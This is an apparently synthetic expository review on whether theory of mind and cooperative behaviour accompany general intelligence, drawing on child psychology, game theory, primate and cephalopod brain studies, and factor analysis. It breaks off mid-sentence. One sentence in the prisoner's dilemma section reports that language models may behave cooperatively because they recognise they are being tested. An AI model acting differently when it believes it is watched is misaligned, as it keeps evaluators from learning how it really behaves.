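# Do theory of mind and cooperation come with general intelligence in evolved and trained agents?

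## What is being compared: reasoning power, theory of mind, cooperative skill and cooperative disposition

Some animals and some machines are good at solving hard problems. Psychologists and evolutionary biologists have long asked whether such agents also tend to understand what others think and want, and whether they tend to cooperate. AI researchers now ask the same about the systems they train.

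A con artist is good at working out what a victim believes and wants, but uses that knowledge to take the victim's money rather than to cooperate. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (2026) treats this kind of inference as a requirement for any successful lie, and cites experiments in which children who lied better also did better on story tasks about other people's thoughts.

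Ants are the opposite case. When longhorn crazy ants carry food too big for one ant, others clear gravel from the path to the nest. To find out what triggers the clearing, Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, replaced the gravel with coloured beads. The ants removed 259 beads in four trials with one large piece of food, but only 12 in six trials with a pile of crumbs that an ant could carry alone. The trigger was fresh scent marks on the ground. Ants that had never met the food cleared beads, and some did so when there was no large load. So an ant can do its part in a joint task without understanding the task's purpose or what another ant wants.

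### Reasoning power and theory of mind

Reasoning power is how well an agent solves varied problems that do not depend on other agents, which is roughly what people mean by raw intelligence. Testers give people number series and pattern puzzles, give animals hidden food to find or a barrier to get around, and give language models (the text-trained programs behind chatbots) problems in mathematics and programming. The problems must be varied because otherwise a pocket calculator would score well by doing arithmetic alone. They must not depend on other agents because a reasoning test full of questions about what a character believes would correlate with theory of mind simply by measuring it.

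Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and to predict its behaviour from that. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in 1978 in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, writing that an individual has a theory of mind "if he imputes mental states to himself ...".

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In its best-known version, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. A child who keeps track of Sally's outdated belief says the basket, while one who answers from their own knowledge says the box. The belief has to be false because both children would say the basket if Anne had left the marble alone. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development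 of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) lists harder versions, including second-order tasks, about what one character thinks another believes, and faux pas stories, in which someone says something awkward without realising it.

Three-year-olds consistently fail the classic false belief tasks, across hundreds of replications. Some of them may understand that another person can be wrong but have trouble setting aside what they themselves know, a difficulty called the "curse of knowledge". *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021) reports that young children pass as often as older ones when they do not have to overcome this difficulty.

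The 1985 study that introduced the Sally-Anne task was an early attempt to separate theory of mind from intelligence. *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2013) recounts that 85% of typically developing children passed and 80% of autistic children failed, although the autistic children's verbal mental age was about a year higher. The researchers inferred that theory of mind is independent of intellectual ability. Other psychologists later challenged the link to autism, and a single task that children can fail for several reasons is weak evidence for such a general claim.

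A correct answer on a theory-of-mind test does not show how the agent reached it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare the false-belief task to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and, if it recognises itself, touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation behind them. They attribute much of the dispute over language models to researchers meaning different things by "having" theory of mind.

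People may not use theory of mind very often either. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) give the example of opening a door for a colleague. One person does it after thinking about what the colleague wants and another does it out of habit, but an observer can't tell the difference. They also describe Maia, a chess program trained on human games. In positions with several sensible options, it predicts a human player's next move about half the time, with no explicit model of what the player is thinking. Prediction from experience can be fairly accurate, but it should break down in new situations, which is the reason for testing with unfamiliar cases.

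### Cooperative skill and cooperative disposition

Cooperative skill is an agent's ability to reach outcomes that are better for all parties when it aims to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) divides it into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. In one of the paper's examples of commitment, driver A wants to cross several lanes, and driver B is willing to make room, but only if A will keep moving and not settle in B's lane. Both drivers would gain, but the deal fails if A cannot make its promise credible.

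Researchers usually measure cooperative skill with joint tasks. AI researchers use Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints, and Overcooked, a video game about sharing a kitchen. Players in both games gain or lose together, so nobody has a reason to cheat and a bad result suggests a lack of skill. These games therefore hardly test trust and commitment, which become problems only when interests partly conflict.

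Dafoe and colleagues count understanding others' beliefs as part of cooperative competence, so under their breakdown theory of mind and cooperative skill go together partly by definition. They also warn that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones. For example, an agent that can make believable promises can probably also make believable threats.

Cooperative disposition is how readily an agent accepts a loss, or gives up an advantage, to benefit others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* makes the same distinction between skill and disposition, using the terms capabilities (what an agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). A skilled negotiator with no interest in anyone else's welfare has plenty of cooperative skill but very little disposition to cooperate. A toddler who offers everyone a bite of biscuit has a strong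 disposition but little skill. Everyday definitions combine the two. For example, *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss et al.) defines cooperation as a group's ability to "successfully and voluntarily" act together toward a common interest, where "successfully" is mostly about skill and "voluntarily" mostly about disposition.

Researchers usually measure cooperative disposition by an agent's choice in a social dilemma, where each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

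### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The most studied social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess against each other. The payoffs below, in points worth half a cent each, are from an experiment in Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). Red's points come first.

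| | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cooperates | 65, 65 | 10, 100 |
| Red defects | 100, 10 | 35, 35 |

If Blue cooperates, Red gets 65 points for cooperating and 100 for defecting. If Blue defects, Red gets 10 for cooperating and 35 for defecting. Defecting earns Red more points either way, and the same is true for Blue, so two players who each maximise their own points get 35 each instead of the 65 they would get by both cooperating. A game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever each player's payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: defecting alone (the temptation), joint cooperation (the reward), joint defection (the punishment) and cooperating alone.

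Notice that Red needs no theory of mind to work this out. Red's best move is the same whatever Blue thinks.

Repeating the game changes the calculation because a player can respond to defection in later rounds. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability 3/4, so that a pair plays four rounds on average, and that Blue cooperates until Red defects and then defects for good. If Red always cooperates, Red expects 4 × 65 = 260 points. If Red defects from the start, Red gets 100 once and then 35 in each of three further rounds on average, or 205 in total, so a purely selfish Red should cooperate. With a continuation probability of 1/2, the average length drops to two rounds. Red then expects 130 points from cooperating and 135 from defecting, so a purely selfish Red should defect.

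Dal Bó used this sensitivity as a test. In a second version of the game, joint cooperation paid 75 each and joint defection 45. With a 1/2 chance of another round, continued cooperation was now worth more than defection, 150 against 145, whereas in the first version it was worth less. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of cases in the second version and under 3% in the first. Across the experiment, people cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot games and 38% of the time when the chance of another round was 3/4.

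In a repeated game with a known last round, both players should defect in that round because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing done in the round before can then change the last one, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the start. In long games, people mostly do not play this way until near the end. One explanation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers is that they cannot, or do not, carry the reasoning that far, though the entry remarks that it seems unfortunate for cooperation to rest on a deficiency. This complicates the link between intelligence and cooperation, since a better reasoner might cooperate less in a game of known length but more in an open-ended one. Dal Bó's players moved in these directions with experience. In the fixed-length games they began with cooperation rates above 20% and learned to defect, while in some of the open-ended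 games they learned to cooperate.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same effect of practice in pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 players. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising the chance of continuation from about 10% to about 90% lifts opening-round cooperation only from 49% to 62% in a player's first repeated game, but from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. A high chance of continuation does not guarantee cooperation. Permanent mutual defection is also stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to stop defecting. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains a good bet for someone unsure what the partner will do.

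Someone who cooperates when the game will probably continue may be doing so only to earn more points, so the choice shows reasoning and foresight at least as much as disposition. An anonymous one-shot game tests disposition better, because the player cannot be rewarded later for cooperating. Even then, the Cooperative AI Foundation urges caution with language models, which may "cooperate" because they are bad at pursuing the goal they were given, because the game appeared in their training text, or because they recognise that they are being tested.

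### Three ways for abilities to go together

The claim that cooperation accompanies intelligence can mean three things. The first is that kinds of agent (species or families of AI models) with more reasoning power cooperate more on average. The second is that, within one kind, individuals who reason better cooperate more. The third is that an agent or lineage cooperates more as its reasoning improves over time. People easily confuse these claims, and the invented numbers below show why they should be kept separate. Each cell gives an individual's reasoning score, then the number of times it cooperates in ten one-shot games.

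| | Individual 1 | Individual 2 | Individual 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind A | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Kind B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Kind C | 7, 8 | 8, 7 | 9, 6 | 8, 7 |

Average reasoning and average cooperation rise together perfectly from row to row. Within each row, however, each extra point of reasoning comes with one less act of cooperation, a perfect negative correlation. Pooling all nine individuals gives a correlation of about +0.7, which would hide the negative correlation within the rows.

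The table also doesn't show how each kind changed over time. Suppose kind C's lineage once averaged 4 for reasoning and 9 for cooperation, then 6 and 8, and now 8 and 7. Kind C is still the cleverest and most cooperative of the three, but it got less cooperative as it got cleverer. Making a particular AI model reason better is also a change over time. We can infer its effects from a comparison of species only by making extra assumptions about what else differs between those species.

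### Selection, and three possible causes

Both evolution and training work by selection, meaning any process that keeps or strengthens variants according to how well they score. In natural selection the score is reproduction, so inherited traits that help animals leave more offspring spread. In training, a computer runs an artificial agent on tasks, scores what it does, and adjusts the agent's internal numbers so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Unlike evolution, training uses a score that developers choose, and it can reshape a single agent without breeding a population. Neither process spreads a trait just because it would be good for everyone. For example, in a population that plays Dal Bó's first game once with random partners and reproduces according to points, defectors outscore cooperators by at least 25 points whatever the mix. Defectors therefore take over, and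 the average payoff falls from 65 towards 35.

If two abilities go together, one may produce the other. Another agent's beliefs are hidden causes of what it does, so a good general reasoner may be able to infer them as it would any other hidden cause. Researchers can test for such a link by changing one ability and measuring the other. Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) describe a 2015 experiment of this kind, in which previously honest children who were trained in theory of mind began to lie about where a sticker was in order to win it. This is decent evidence that theory of mind can cause deception. Gao and colleagues also cite work that associates theory of mind with helpful behaviour, so the same ability seems to support both deception and helping.

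Both abilities may instead draw on a shared mechanism, such as memory, attention or language. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite a review of 40 brain studies in which theory-of-mind tasks regularly engaged regions that also handle decision-making, language and attention. They conclude that theory of mind is a varying set of processes spread across the brain. The overlap fits the idea of a shared mechanism but is only suggestive, since one brain region can do several unrelated jobs.

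It is also possible that the same environment selects for both abilities, even if they share no mechanism. Group life, for example, might favor animals that are good at solving problems and, separately, at understanding their companions. The social intelligence hypothesis holds that the demands of group life were a main cause of high intelligence.

The three causes should lead to different results when someone raises an agent's reasoning power and changes nothing else. If reasoning produces theory of mind, theory of mind should improve too. If the two share a mechanism, theory of mind should improve only if the change improved that mechanism, and not if the agent merely learned tricks for one sort of puzzle. If a common environment produced both, there is no reason to expect theory of mind to improve, and an agent trained in a setting that scores only mathematics could become very good at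 mathematics and stay poor at inferring what others think or feel.

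## Does group life select for intelligence? The comparison of species

Primates have a larger share of species living in stable groups than any other order of mammals, and they have large brains for their bodies. The social intelligence hypothesis links the two facts. Jolly, in a 1966 paper on lemurs, and Humphrey, in the 1976 essay *The social function of intellect*, argued that primates became clever largely because other primates are hard to deal with. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) lists some of the difficulties of living in a group, which include keeping up several relationships at once, watching what the others are doing, and working out who would make a good partner.

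Later researchers disagreed about which difficulty matters most. Byrne and Whiten's Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis stresses manipulation. Group members try to outwit one another over food and mates, and each gain in cunning forces the rest to catch up. Dunbar's social brain hypothesis holds that group size matters most, because members of a large group need a large brain, and especially a large neocortex (the outer layer of the mammalian brain), to keep the group together despite their conflicts. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which stresses social learning, a large brain is an advantage because it lets an animal learn useful behaviour from others.

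These versions have different implications for cooperation. If larger brains evolved for manipulating companions, group life selected for theory of mind as a competitive skill. If they evolved for holding groups together, intelligence should come with some skill at coordination. If they evolved for social learning, the only cooperation needed is little more than tolerating a companion who watches.

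Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that manipulation gives an animal no reason to stay in a group where others exploit it. Herds would also offer plenty of animals to manipulate, yet hoofed animals that gather on rich pasture show no Machiavellian behaviour and don't have large brains. They also argue against social learning, pointing out that technical skill and culture turn up in only a few primate species, whereas brain size varies across the whole order. Dunbar and Shultz have their own explanation to defend, but these objections are reasonable.

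### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the hypothesis needs more steps than its supporters usually list:

1. Group life sets problems that depend on what other animals do.
2. Animals that solve these problems better leave more offspring.
3. Offspring inherit part of the ability.
4. So, over generations, group life improves the ability to solve social problems.
5. The same ability also solves problems that have nothing to do with other animals.
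6. So group life raises reasoning power.

There is good evidence that social success benefits animals. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) cites many studies of monkeys, apes and other mammals in which well-connected animals were healthier, lived longer or raised more young. It is less clear that intelligence makes an animal well connected.

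The evidence that intelligence is inherited is weaker. The University of Western Australia's *Social smarts trump genetics when it comes to cluey magpies* (2024) reports that in wild Australian magpies, having a clever mother did not guarantee clever young, but young birds from larger groups did better at learning tasks than those from smaller ones. The finding covers one species and one kind of task, so it hardly refutes the claim that animals inherit cognitive ability in general.

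For this topic, the most important question is whether selection for social ability also improves general ability. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) describe two positions in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*. On the domain-specific view, large groups favour skills for tracking relationships and outcompeting rivals but leave navigation and foraging skills largely unchanged. On the domain-general view, reasoning about companions and reasoning about objects are linked, so they should improve together. Shultz and Dunbar favour the domain-general view, arguing that causal reasoning and impulse control are useful both for dealing with companions and for finding food.

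If the domain-specific view is right, group life could produce animals with excellent theory of mind and ordinary reasoning power.

### Comparing species that are related

Researchers usually test the hypothesis by regression. They take many species and estimate something like

log(brain size) = a + b × log(body size) + c × (sociality) + error,

where sociality might be average group size, or 1 for social species and 0 for solitary ones. If c is reliably above zero, social species have larger brains than their body size predicts. Some researchers put performance on a task in place of brain size.

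Comparisons between species are hard to interpret because related species may have inherited their traits from a common ancestor. Imagine eight species in two families. All four in one family live in packs and have large brains, and all four in the other are solitary and have small brains. If the species were independent and four of the eight got large brains at random, the chance that these would be exactly the four social ones would be 1 in 70. But if each family inherited both traits from a single ancestor, social life and brain size diverged only once, and the chance that the social family would have the larger brains is 1 in 2.

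Suppose the same eight species were instead four pairs of close relatives, each with one social and one solitary species. The chance that the social species would have the larger brain in all four pairs by luck alone is 1 in 16. Such a result would be better evidence than the two families gave, even though the raw average brain sizes of social and solitary species could be the same in both arrangements.

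An analysis of carnivores found that species with large brains for their body size were more often social. According to *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*, Finarelli and Flynn showed in 2009 that the trend disappeared when they left out the dog family. Bears and the weasel family also have relatively large brains, but they are mostly solitary.

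The usual correction is phylogenetic generalised least squares. It uses a family tree and assumes that two species resemble each other in proportion to the evolutionary history they share, so close relatives with similar brains add little evidence. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) think the common form of this method is unsuitable for studying adaptation because it assumes that brains adjust instantly to a new way of life. A species that recently began living in groups may still have a brain suited to solitary life.

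Grabowski and colleagues therefore used a model that also estimates how fast brains evolve towards the best size for a way of life. In 128 primate species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size didn't explain. Lineages that shifted to more complex social lives evolved relatively larger brains, and those that shifted to eating leaves evolved relatively smaller ones. So the social effect remained under better statistics, at least in primates.

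### The 2024 meta-analysis

The broadest support comes from Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*. They collected 584 effect sizes from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals. Each effect size measures the strength of the link between sociality and cognition on a scale that is common to all the studies. The link was positive across species, among individuals within a species, and in studies of how animals develop. Its strength did not differ significantly between studies of brains and studies of performance, between measures of sociality, between groups of animals, or between captivity and the wild.

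Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, point out, though, that the vast majority of the studies are of primates, other mammals and birds. Insects were the only invertebrates included, and there were few studies of them given how large the group is. A finding of "no difference between groups of animals" therefore means little for groups that researchers have barely sampled.

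Results across the whole field may also be inflated, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, and small studies produce more striking results by luck. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues reanalysed 28 such papers on animal cognition, including Speechley's, and corrected for this bias where they detected it. Of the 31 average effects that had been statistically significant, 18 no longer were. They also estimated that a typical single study had only about a 9% chance of detecting an effect of the corrected size. Because these figures describe the field as a whole, they lower confidence in the 2024 result but don't overturn it.

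Even if the link is real at all three levels, only some of it is evidence about selection. Ashton and colleagues tested wild magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds on four tasks, which included spatial memory and learning to reverse a learned rule. Birds in larger groups did better overall. They tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after leaving the nest, and the link with group size emerged only as the birds got older. So living in a large group seems to make a magpie cleverer during its lifetime, which would produce a correlation between group size and cognition even if selection had never favoured intelligence. Females that scored better did have more reproductive success, so selection could favour the ability if their young inherited it.

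### Neocortex, whole brain and diet

Primate studies have produced contradictory results for decades, and Shultz and Dunbar think this is mostly because researchers measured different things. They gathered 44 published analyses and sorted them by brain measure. Relative brain size is brain size adjusted for body size, and neocortex ratio is the size of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain. The cells show how many studies found a link, out of those that looked for one.

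| Brain measure | Cognition and innovation | Sociality | Diet and other ecology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute brain size | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Neocortex size | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 | none looked |
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Relative brain size | 3 of 9 | 7 of 15 | leaf-eating 6 of 7, home range 1 of 5 |

Researchers who use relative brain size will therefore tend to find that diet matters, while those who use the neocortex ratio will tend to find that social life matters. Many of these studies share the same brain data, so six out of six is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

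Shultz and Dunbar then ran a path analysis to try to work out which of several correlated traits are directly linked. For each trait, they searched for the set of other traits that best predicted it. If fruit-eaters had large brains only because they lived in large groups, for example, fruit-eating would not help to predict brain size once group size was in the model. Body size, group size and fruit-eating all helped to predict the size of the whole brain. When they separated the neocortex from the rest of the brain, group size went with a larger neocortex, while fruit-eating went with a *smaller* neocortex and a larger remainder. This offers a way to reconcile the two sides. But the data describe living species at a single time, so an arrow in the resulting diagram means that one trait helps to predict another, not that it evolved first.

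In the same paper, Shultz and Dunbar recorded whether each of 129 primate species showed various behaviours, and found that the behaviours fell into two clusters. One contained tool use, innovation, extractive foraging and social learning, along with deception, coalitions and policing (stepping in to stop others' fights). The other contained shared infant care, care by fathers, cooperative breeding and joint defence of a range.

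Genera that scored high on the cluster of behaviours that includes tool use and deception had larger brains, lived in larger groups and did better in laboratory tests. Social and technical behaviours therefore go together across species, which is decent support for the domain-general view. Genera that scored high on shared care and joint defence had smaller brains in absolute terms, although this link fell just short of significance after controlling for body size. Coalitions are also a form of cooperation, usually against others in the group, but in primates the kinds of cooperation that look most generous do not go with large brains.

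The best-known result against the social explanation is a 2017 analysis of 144 primate species by DeCasien, Williams and Higham, which found that diet predicted brain size and sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. The usual explanation is that ripe fruit is scattered and short-lived, so finding it takes memory and planning. Shultz and Dunbar reply that the diet data conflict with other published data and that the diet categories are defined inconsistently.

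Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared models for 83 primates and 85 carnivores, using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra variables. Lower scores are better, and a gap of more than 6 is strong evidence for the lower-scoring model. For primate brain size, the best purely social model scored −184.2 and the best purely ecological one −190.8, which is strong evidence for the ecological model. The best model overall scored −208.5 and included group size, the number of food types a species eats, and three measures of how slowly the species develops and ages. In that model, group size had a small effect, with a doubling going with a brain about 3% larger. A model with no social variable scored almost as well.

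The best model for the neocortex in the same study included diet and home range but no social variable, which is hard to reconcile with Shultz and Dunbar's account. In carnivores, none of the best models included a social variable.

Some of this disagreement may come from treating social and ecological causes as rivals. Larger groups have to travel over larger areas to feed everyone. If group size leads to a larger home range, a regression that controls for home range will hide part of the effect of group size. Whether eating fruit led to larger brains is also unsettled. *Whatever you want* notes that a large brain that evolved for some other reason might simply need richer food. The paper tests combinations of the usual predictors on primate brain data and calls inconsistent results "the rule, not the exception".

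### Six species of lemur

Few researchers have measured both social and non-social ability in the same species and tested which of the two group size predicts. MacLean and colleagues did so with 96 lemurs from six species. Group size and brain size are not correlated in lemurs, so an effect of one can't be mistaken for an effect of the other.

In the social task, a lemur could try to take food from in front of either of two people. One could see the food and would pull it away if the lemur approached. The other could not see it, because their back was turned, their head faced the other way, or a headband covered their eyes. A lemur choosing at random would choose the second person half the time.

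| Species | Typical group size | Correct in social task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring-tailed lemur | 15.6 | 75% |
| Black lemur | 9.9 | 58% |
| Brown lemur | 8.5 | 63% |
| Coquerel's sifaka | 6.1 | 64% |
| Ruffed lemur | 5.4 | 48% |
| Mongoose lemur | 3.0 | 55% |

Each additional member in a species' typical group was associated with a score about 1.65 percentage points higher on the social task. The non-social task tested self-control. Food sat inside a transparent cylinder, and the lemur had to reach around to the open side instead of grabbing at the front. Group size did not predict scores on this task, and the ruffed lemur, which scored lowest on the social task, scored highest on this one. Brain size did not predict scores on either task.

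This evidence for the domain-specific view is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rests on only six data points, and the social result is significant at p = .03 on a one-tailed test. Without ring-tailed lemurs, group size still predicted choices when one person's back was turned, but not in the other conditions. The estimate for the non-social task was 0.65 points per group member with a standard error of about 1.5, so an effect as large as the social one is well within the margin of error. The study found a link with group size in the social task and not in the non-social one, but it did not show that the link differs between the two tasks.

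The social task may not measure theory of mind either. Lemurs picked the right person when the cue was the body or the head, but were at chance (51%) when the only cue was whether the headband covered the eyes or the mouth. A lemur that had learned to avoid faces would behave much like one that understood what the person could see. The task also measures how well a lemur steals food, so it fits Byrne and Whiten's version best.

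### Poor measures and reversed causes

Sceptics of this literature say that brain size is a poor proxy for intelligence. The lemurs are evidence for this, as are crows and parrots, whose small brains are so dense with neurons that some researchers think their processing power is similar to that of primates. Shultz and Dunbar reply that within primates, absolute brain size and neocortex size predict performance in nearly every study that has checked. They argue that correcting for body size measures whether a brain is larger than expected for the body, which is a poor guide to how much information it can process.

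This reply defends brain size as a measure of intelligence but somewhat weakens the social hypothesis. Basava and colleagues describe a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted self-control in experiments, but group size did not. If large groups had selected for general ability through larger brains, group size should have correlated at least weakly with self-control.

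Group size is an even cruder measure because it doesn't show whether animals have relationships to maintain, as ten baboons do and a hundred wildebeest may not. Basava and colleagues list results that don't fit a simple rule that larger groups go with larger brains. Birds in groups of 5 to 30 seem to have larger brains than either solitary birds or those in big flocks, whales and dolphins show a similar peak at middling group sizes, and solitary African mole-rats have larger brains than social ones. Within a species, Scimex's *Aggressive, bullying magpies aren't as smart as their victims* reports that a magpie's place in its social network predicted learning better than the size of its group, and that the targets of aggression did better.

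Defenders of the hypothesis answer that group size is a proxy for several demands, including competition and coordination, and that the quality of relationships matters more in some animals, such as pair bonds in birds and hoofed mammals. That may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A researcher who can choose between group size, pair bonds, network position and mating system after seeing the data will usually find one that correlates. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating in advance which measure they will use and what result would count against the hypothesis.

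The remaining worry is that large brains may make large groups possible, rather than large groups selecting for large brains. Dunbar's 1992 paper described neocortex size as a constraint on group size. Shultz and Dunbar reply that stable groups appeared when primates shifted from night-time to daytime activity, while tool use and extractive foraging appeared much later and in only a few lineages. This is a fair argument that social life came before clever foraging, but it doesn't show that large groups came before large brains.

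Dunbar (2025), in *What relative neocortex size tells us about social evolution*, reports that the neocortex grew in three waves that correspond to increases in group size. Again, we would expect this pattern whichever came first, or if each drove the other. Experiments can establish the direction of cause within an animal's lifetime. Ashton and colleagues cite one in which researchers raised cichlid fish in groups of different sizes, and those from larger groups developed differences in the size of several brain regions. But such an experiment shows how group size affects a developing brain, not how selection acted over millions of years.

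### Two routes to a large brain

Muthukrishna and colleagues built a mathematical model that drops the assumption that large brains have a single cause. As Basava and colleagues explain it (Muthukrishna is one of them), each animal in the model has a brain size, a stock of useful knowledge, and a degree of reliance on learning from others as opposed to learning alone. Three assumptions connect these:

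- A larger brain costs more, mainly in calories and in time to develop.
- A larger brain can hold more knowledge, such as where food is or how to avoid predators.
- An animal with more knowledge survives better or has more offspring.

Selection then enlarges the brain as long as the added knowledge benefits the animal more than the larger brain burdens it. Knowing how to get food is more useful where calories are plentiful, so brains grow larger there whether or not the animals are social. Animals can gain this knowledge alone or from others, and selection favours social learning when they copy one another accurately compared with how well they discover things alone. Larger groups then help because they offer more individuals to learn from, and a long childhood helps because there is a lot to learn. This account is called the cultural brain hypothesis. When the researchers simulated many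 combinations of conditions, only a small range produced mainly social learners. A still narrower range led to runaway growth in knowledge and brain size, which they compare to human evolution.

Most conditions produced animals that relied on trial and error. Some of these animals also evolved large brains, if the environment was rich enough and they were good at learning alone. Basava and colleagues call this the asocial brain hypothesis. Companions are of little use to these animals, so brain size should have a weak link with sociality, no link, or a negative one. Childhood should also be short, because there is no group knowledge to absorb and the animal needs to start using what it has learned.

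In the model, theory of mind is only one of several things that might make copying more accurate, and there is no separate variable for willingness to help. The model also uses one variable for brain size and another for knowledge of every kind. This builds in the same domain-general step, the assumption that a brain which grew for one purpose is available for others.

Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are a natural test of whether intelligence can evolve without group life. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so their large brains evolved separately. They mostly live short, solitary lives, give their young little or no care, and often die after breeding once. Basava and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, searched 3,933 papers, and assembled data on all 79 species with usable measurements of adult brains.

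They measured brain size on a logarithmic scale in standard deviations, where 1 is a typical difference between species, and adjusted for body size and shared ancestry. Species that live on or near the sea floor had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger than those of open-water species (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). The sea floor, especially in shallow water, tends to offer more food and more varied food. Species that live in shoals had brains 0.26 standard deviations smaller than the rest, but the interval ran from −0.60 to 0.17, so there may be no difference. The estimate for shoaling was about the same among squid and cuttlefish alone, so it was not produced only by clever, solitary octopuses.

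The habitat result is more informative than the social one. A prediction of "weak, absent or negative" fits almost any outcome except a clear positive link, so the social result was unlikely to count against the asocial hypothesis. The study covers only about a tenth of living cephalopod species. Like the primate studies, it leaves the direction of causation uncertain, because large brains may have come first and allowed cephalopods to exploit the sea floor. A shoal of squid is also not much like a troop of baboons, so the data provide little evidence about whether complex social life enlarges brains where it exists.

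Octopuses show that a lineage can evolve a large brain without living in groups. The common octopus uses tools, finds its way around and solves problems, which is reasonable evidence that it can reason as well as having a large brain. None of the octopuses and their close relatives in the sample live in shoals, and researchers have recorded cannibalism in at least 21 of the 79 species.

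## Do social and non-social abilities rise together in individuals?

To find out whether the cleverer members of a species are also better at understanding other individuals, psychologists give many members the same tests and check whether those who do well on the non-social tests also do well on the social ones. Comparisons between species can't answer this question.

### How to extract a general factor

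In people, scores on almost any two mental tests correlate positively. A correlation, written r, is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor, g, lies behind all these correlations. Suppose that a large group of people takes four tests, the last of them about other people's beliefs, and the scores correlate as follows (the numbers are invented):

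| | Memory | Numbers | Beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Memory | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | | | 0.30 |

This calculation assumes that each score depends on one shared factor plus something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the shared factor. If two tests correlate only because of that factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If the first three tests have loadings p, m and n, then pm = 0.56, pn = 0.48 and mn = 0.42. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives p² = 0.64, so p = 0.8, m = 0.7 and n = 0.6. The beliefs test has a correlation of 0.40 with the first test, so its loading is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5.

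The two correlations not yet used provide a check on the loadings. The loadings predict correlations of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 between memory and beliefs and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between numbers and beliefs, and both match the table. Real data never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the loadings that most closely reproduce the correlations.

A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of about 44%. The beliefs test depends on the factor least, but that doesn't mean there is a separate social ability. Researchers need a second social test to look for one. If that test also had a loading of 0.5, the general factor alone would predict a correlation of 0.25 between the two social tests. An actual correlation of 0.55 would suggest that they share something the other tests lack.

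Animal researchers often use principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. With four tests, this sum, called the first component, always captures at least 25% of the total variation, even if the tests have nothing in common, and in a small sample it will capture more by chance. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, recommend a form of factor analysis that uses only the variation the tests share.

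They also showed how much the choice of tests matters. They gave nine tasks to 31 young pheasants and found no significant general factor. But when they analyzed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, 14 sets produced a significant factor, which explained 28% to 35% of the variation. A researcher who used only one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

### How unreliable tests hide a correlation

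A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between individuals, with the rest coming from luck, distraction and other noise. Noise makes scores more spread out without making them rise and fall together, so it pulls correlations towards zero:

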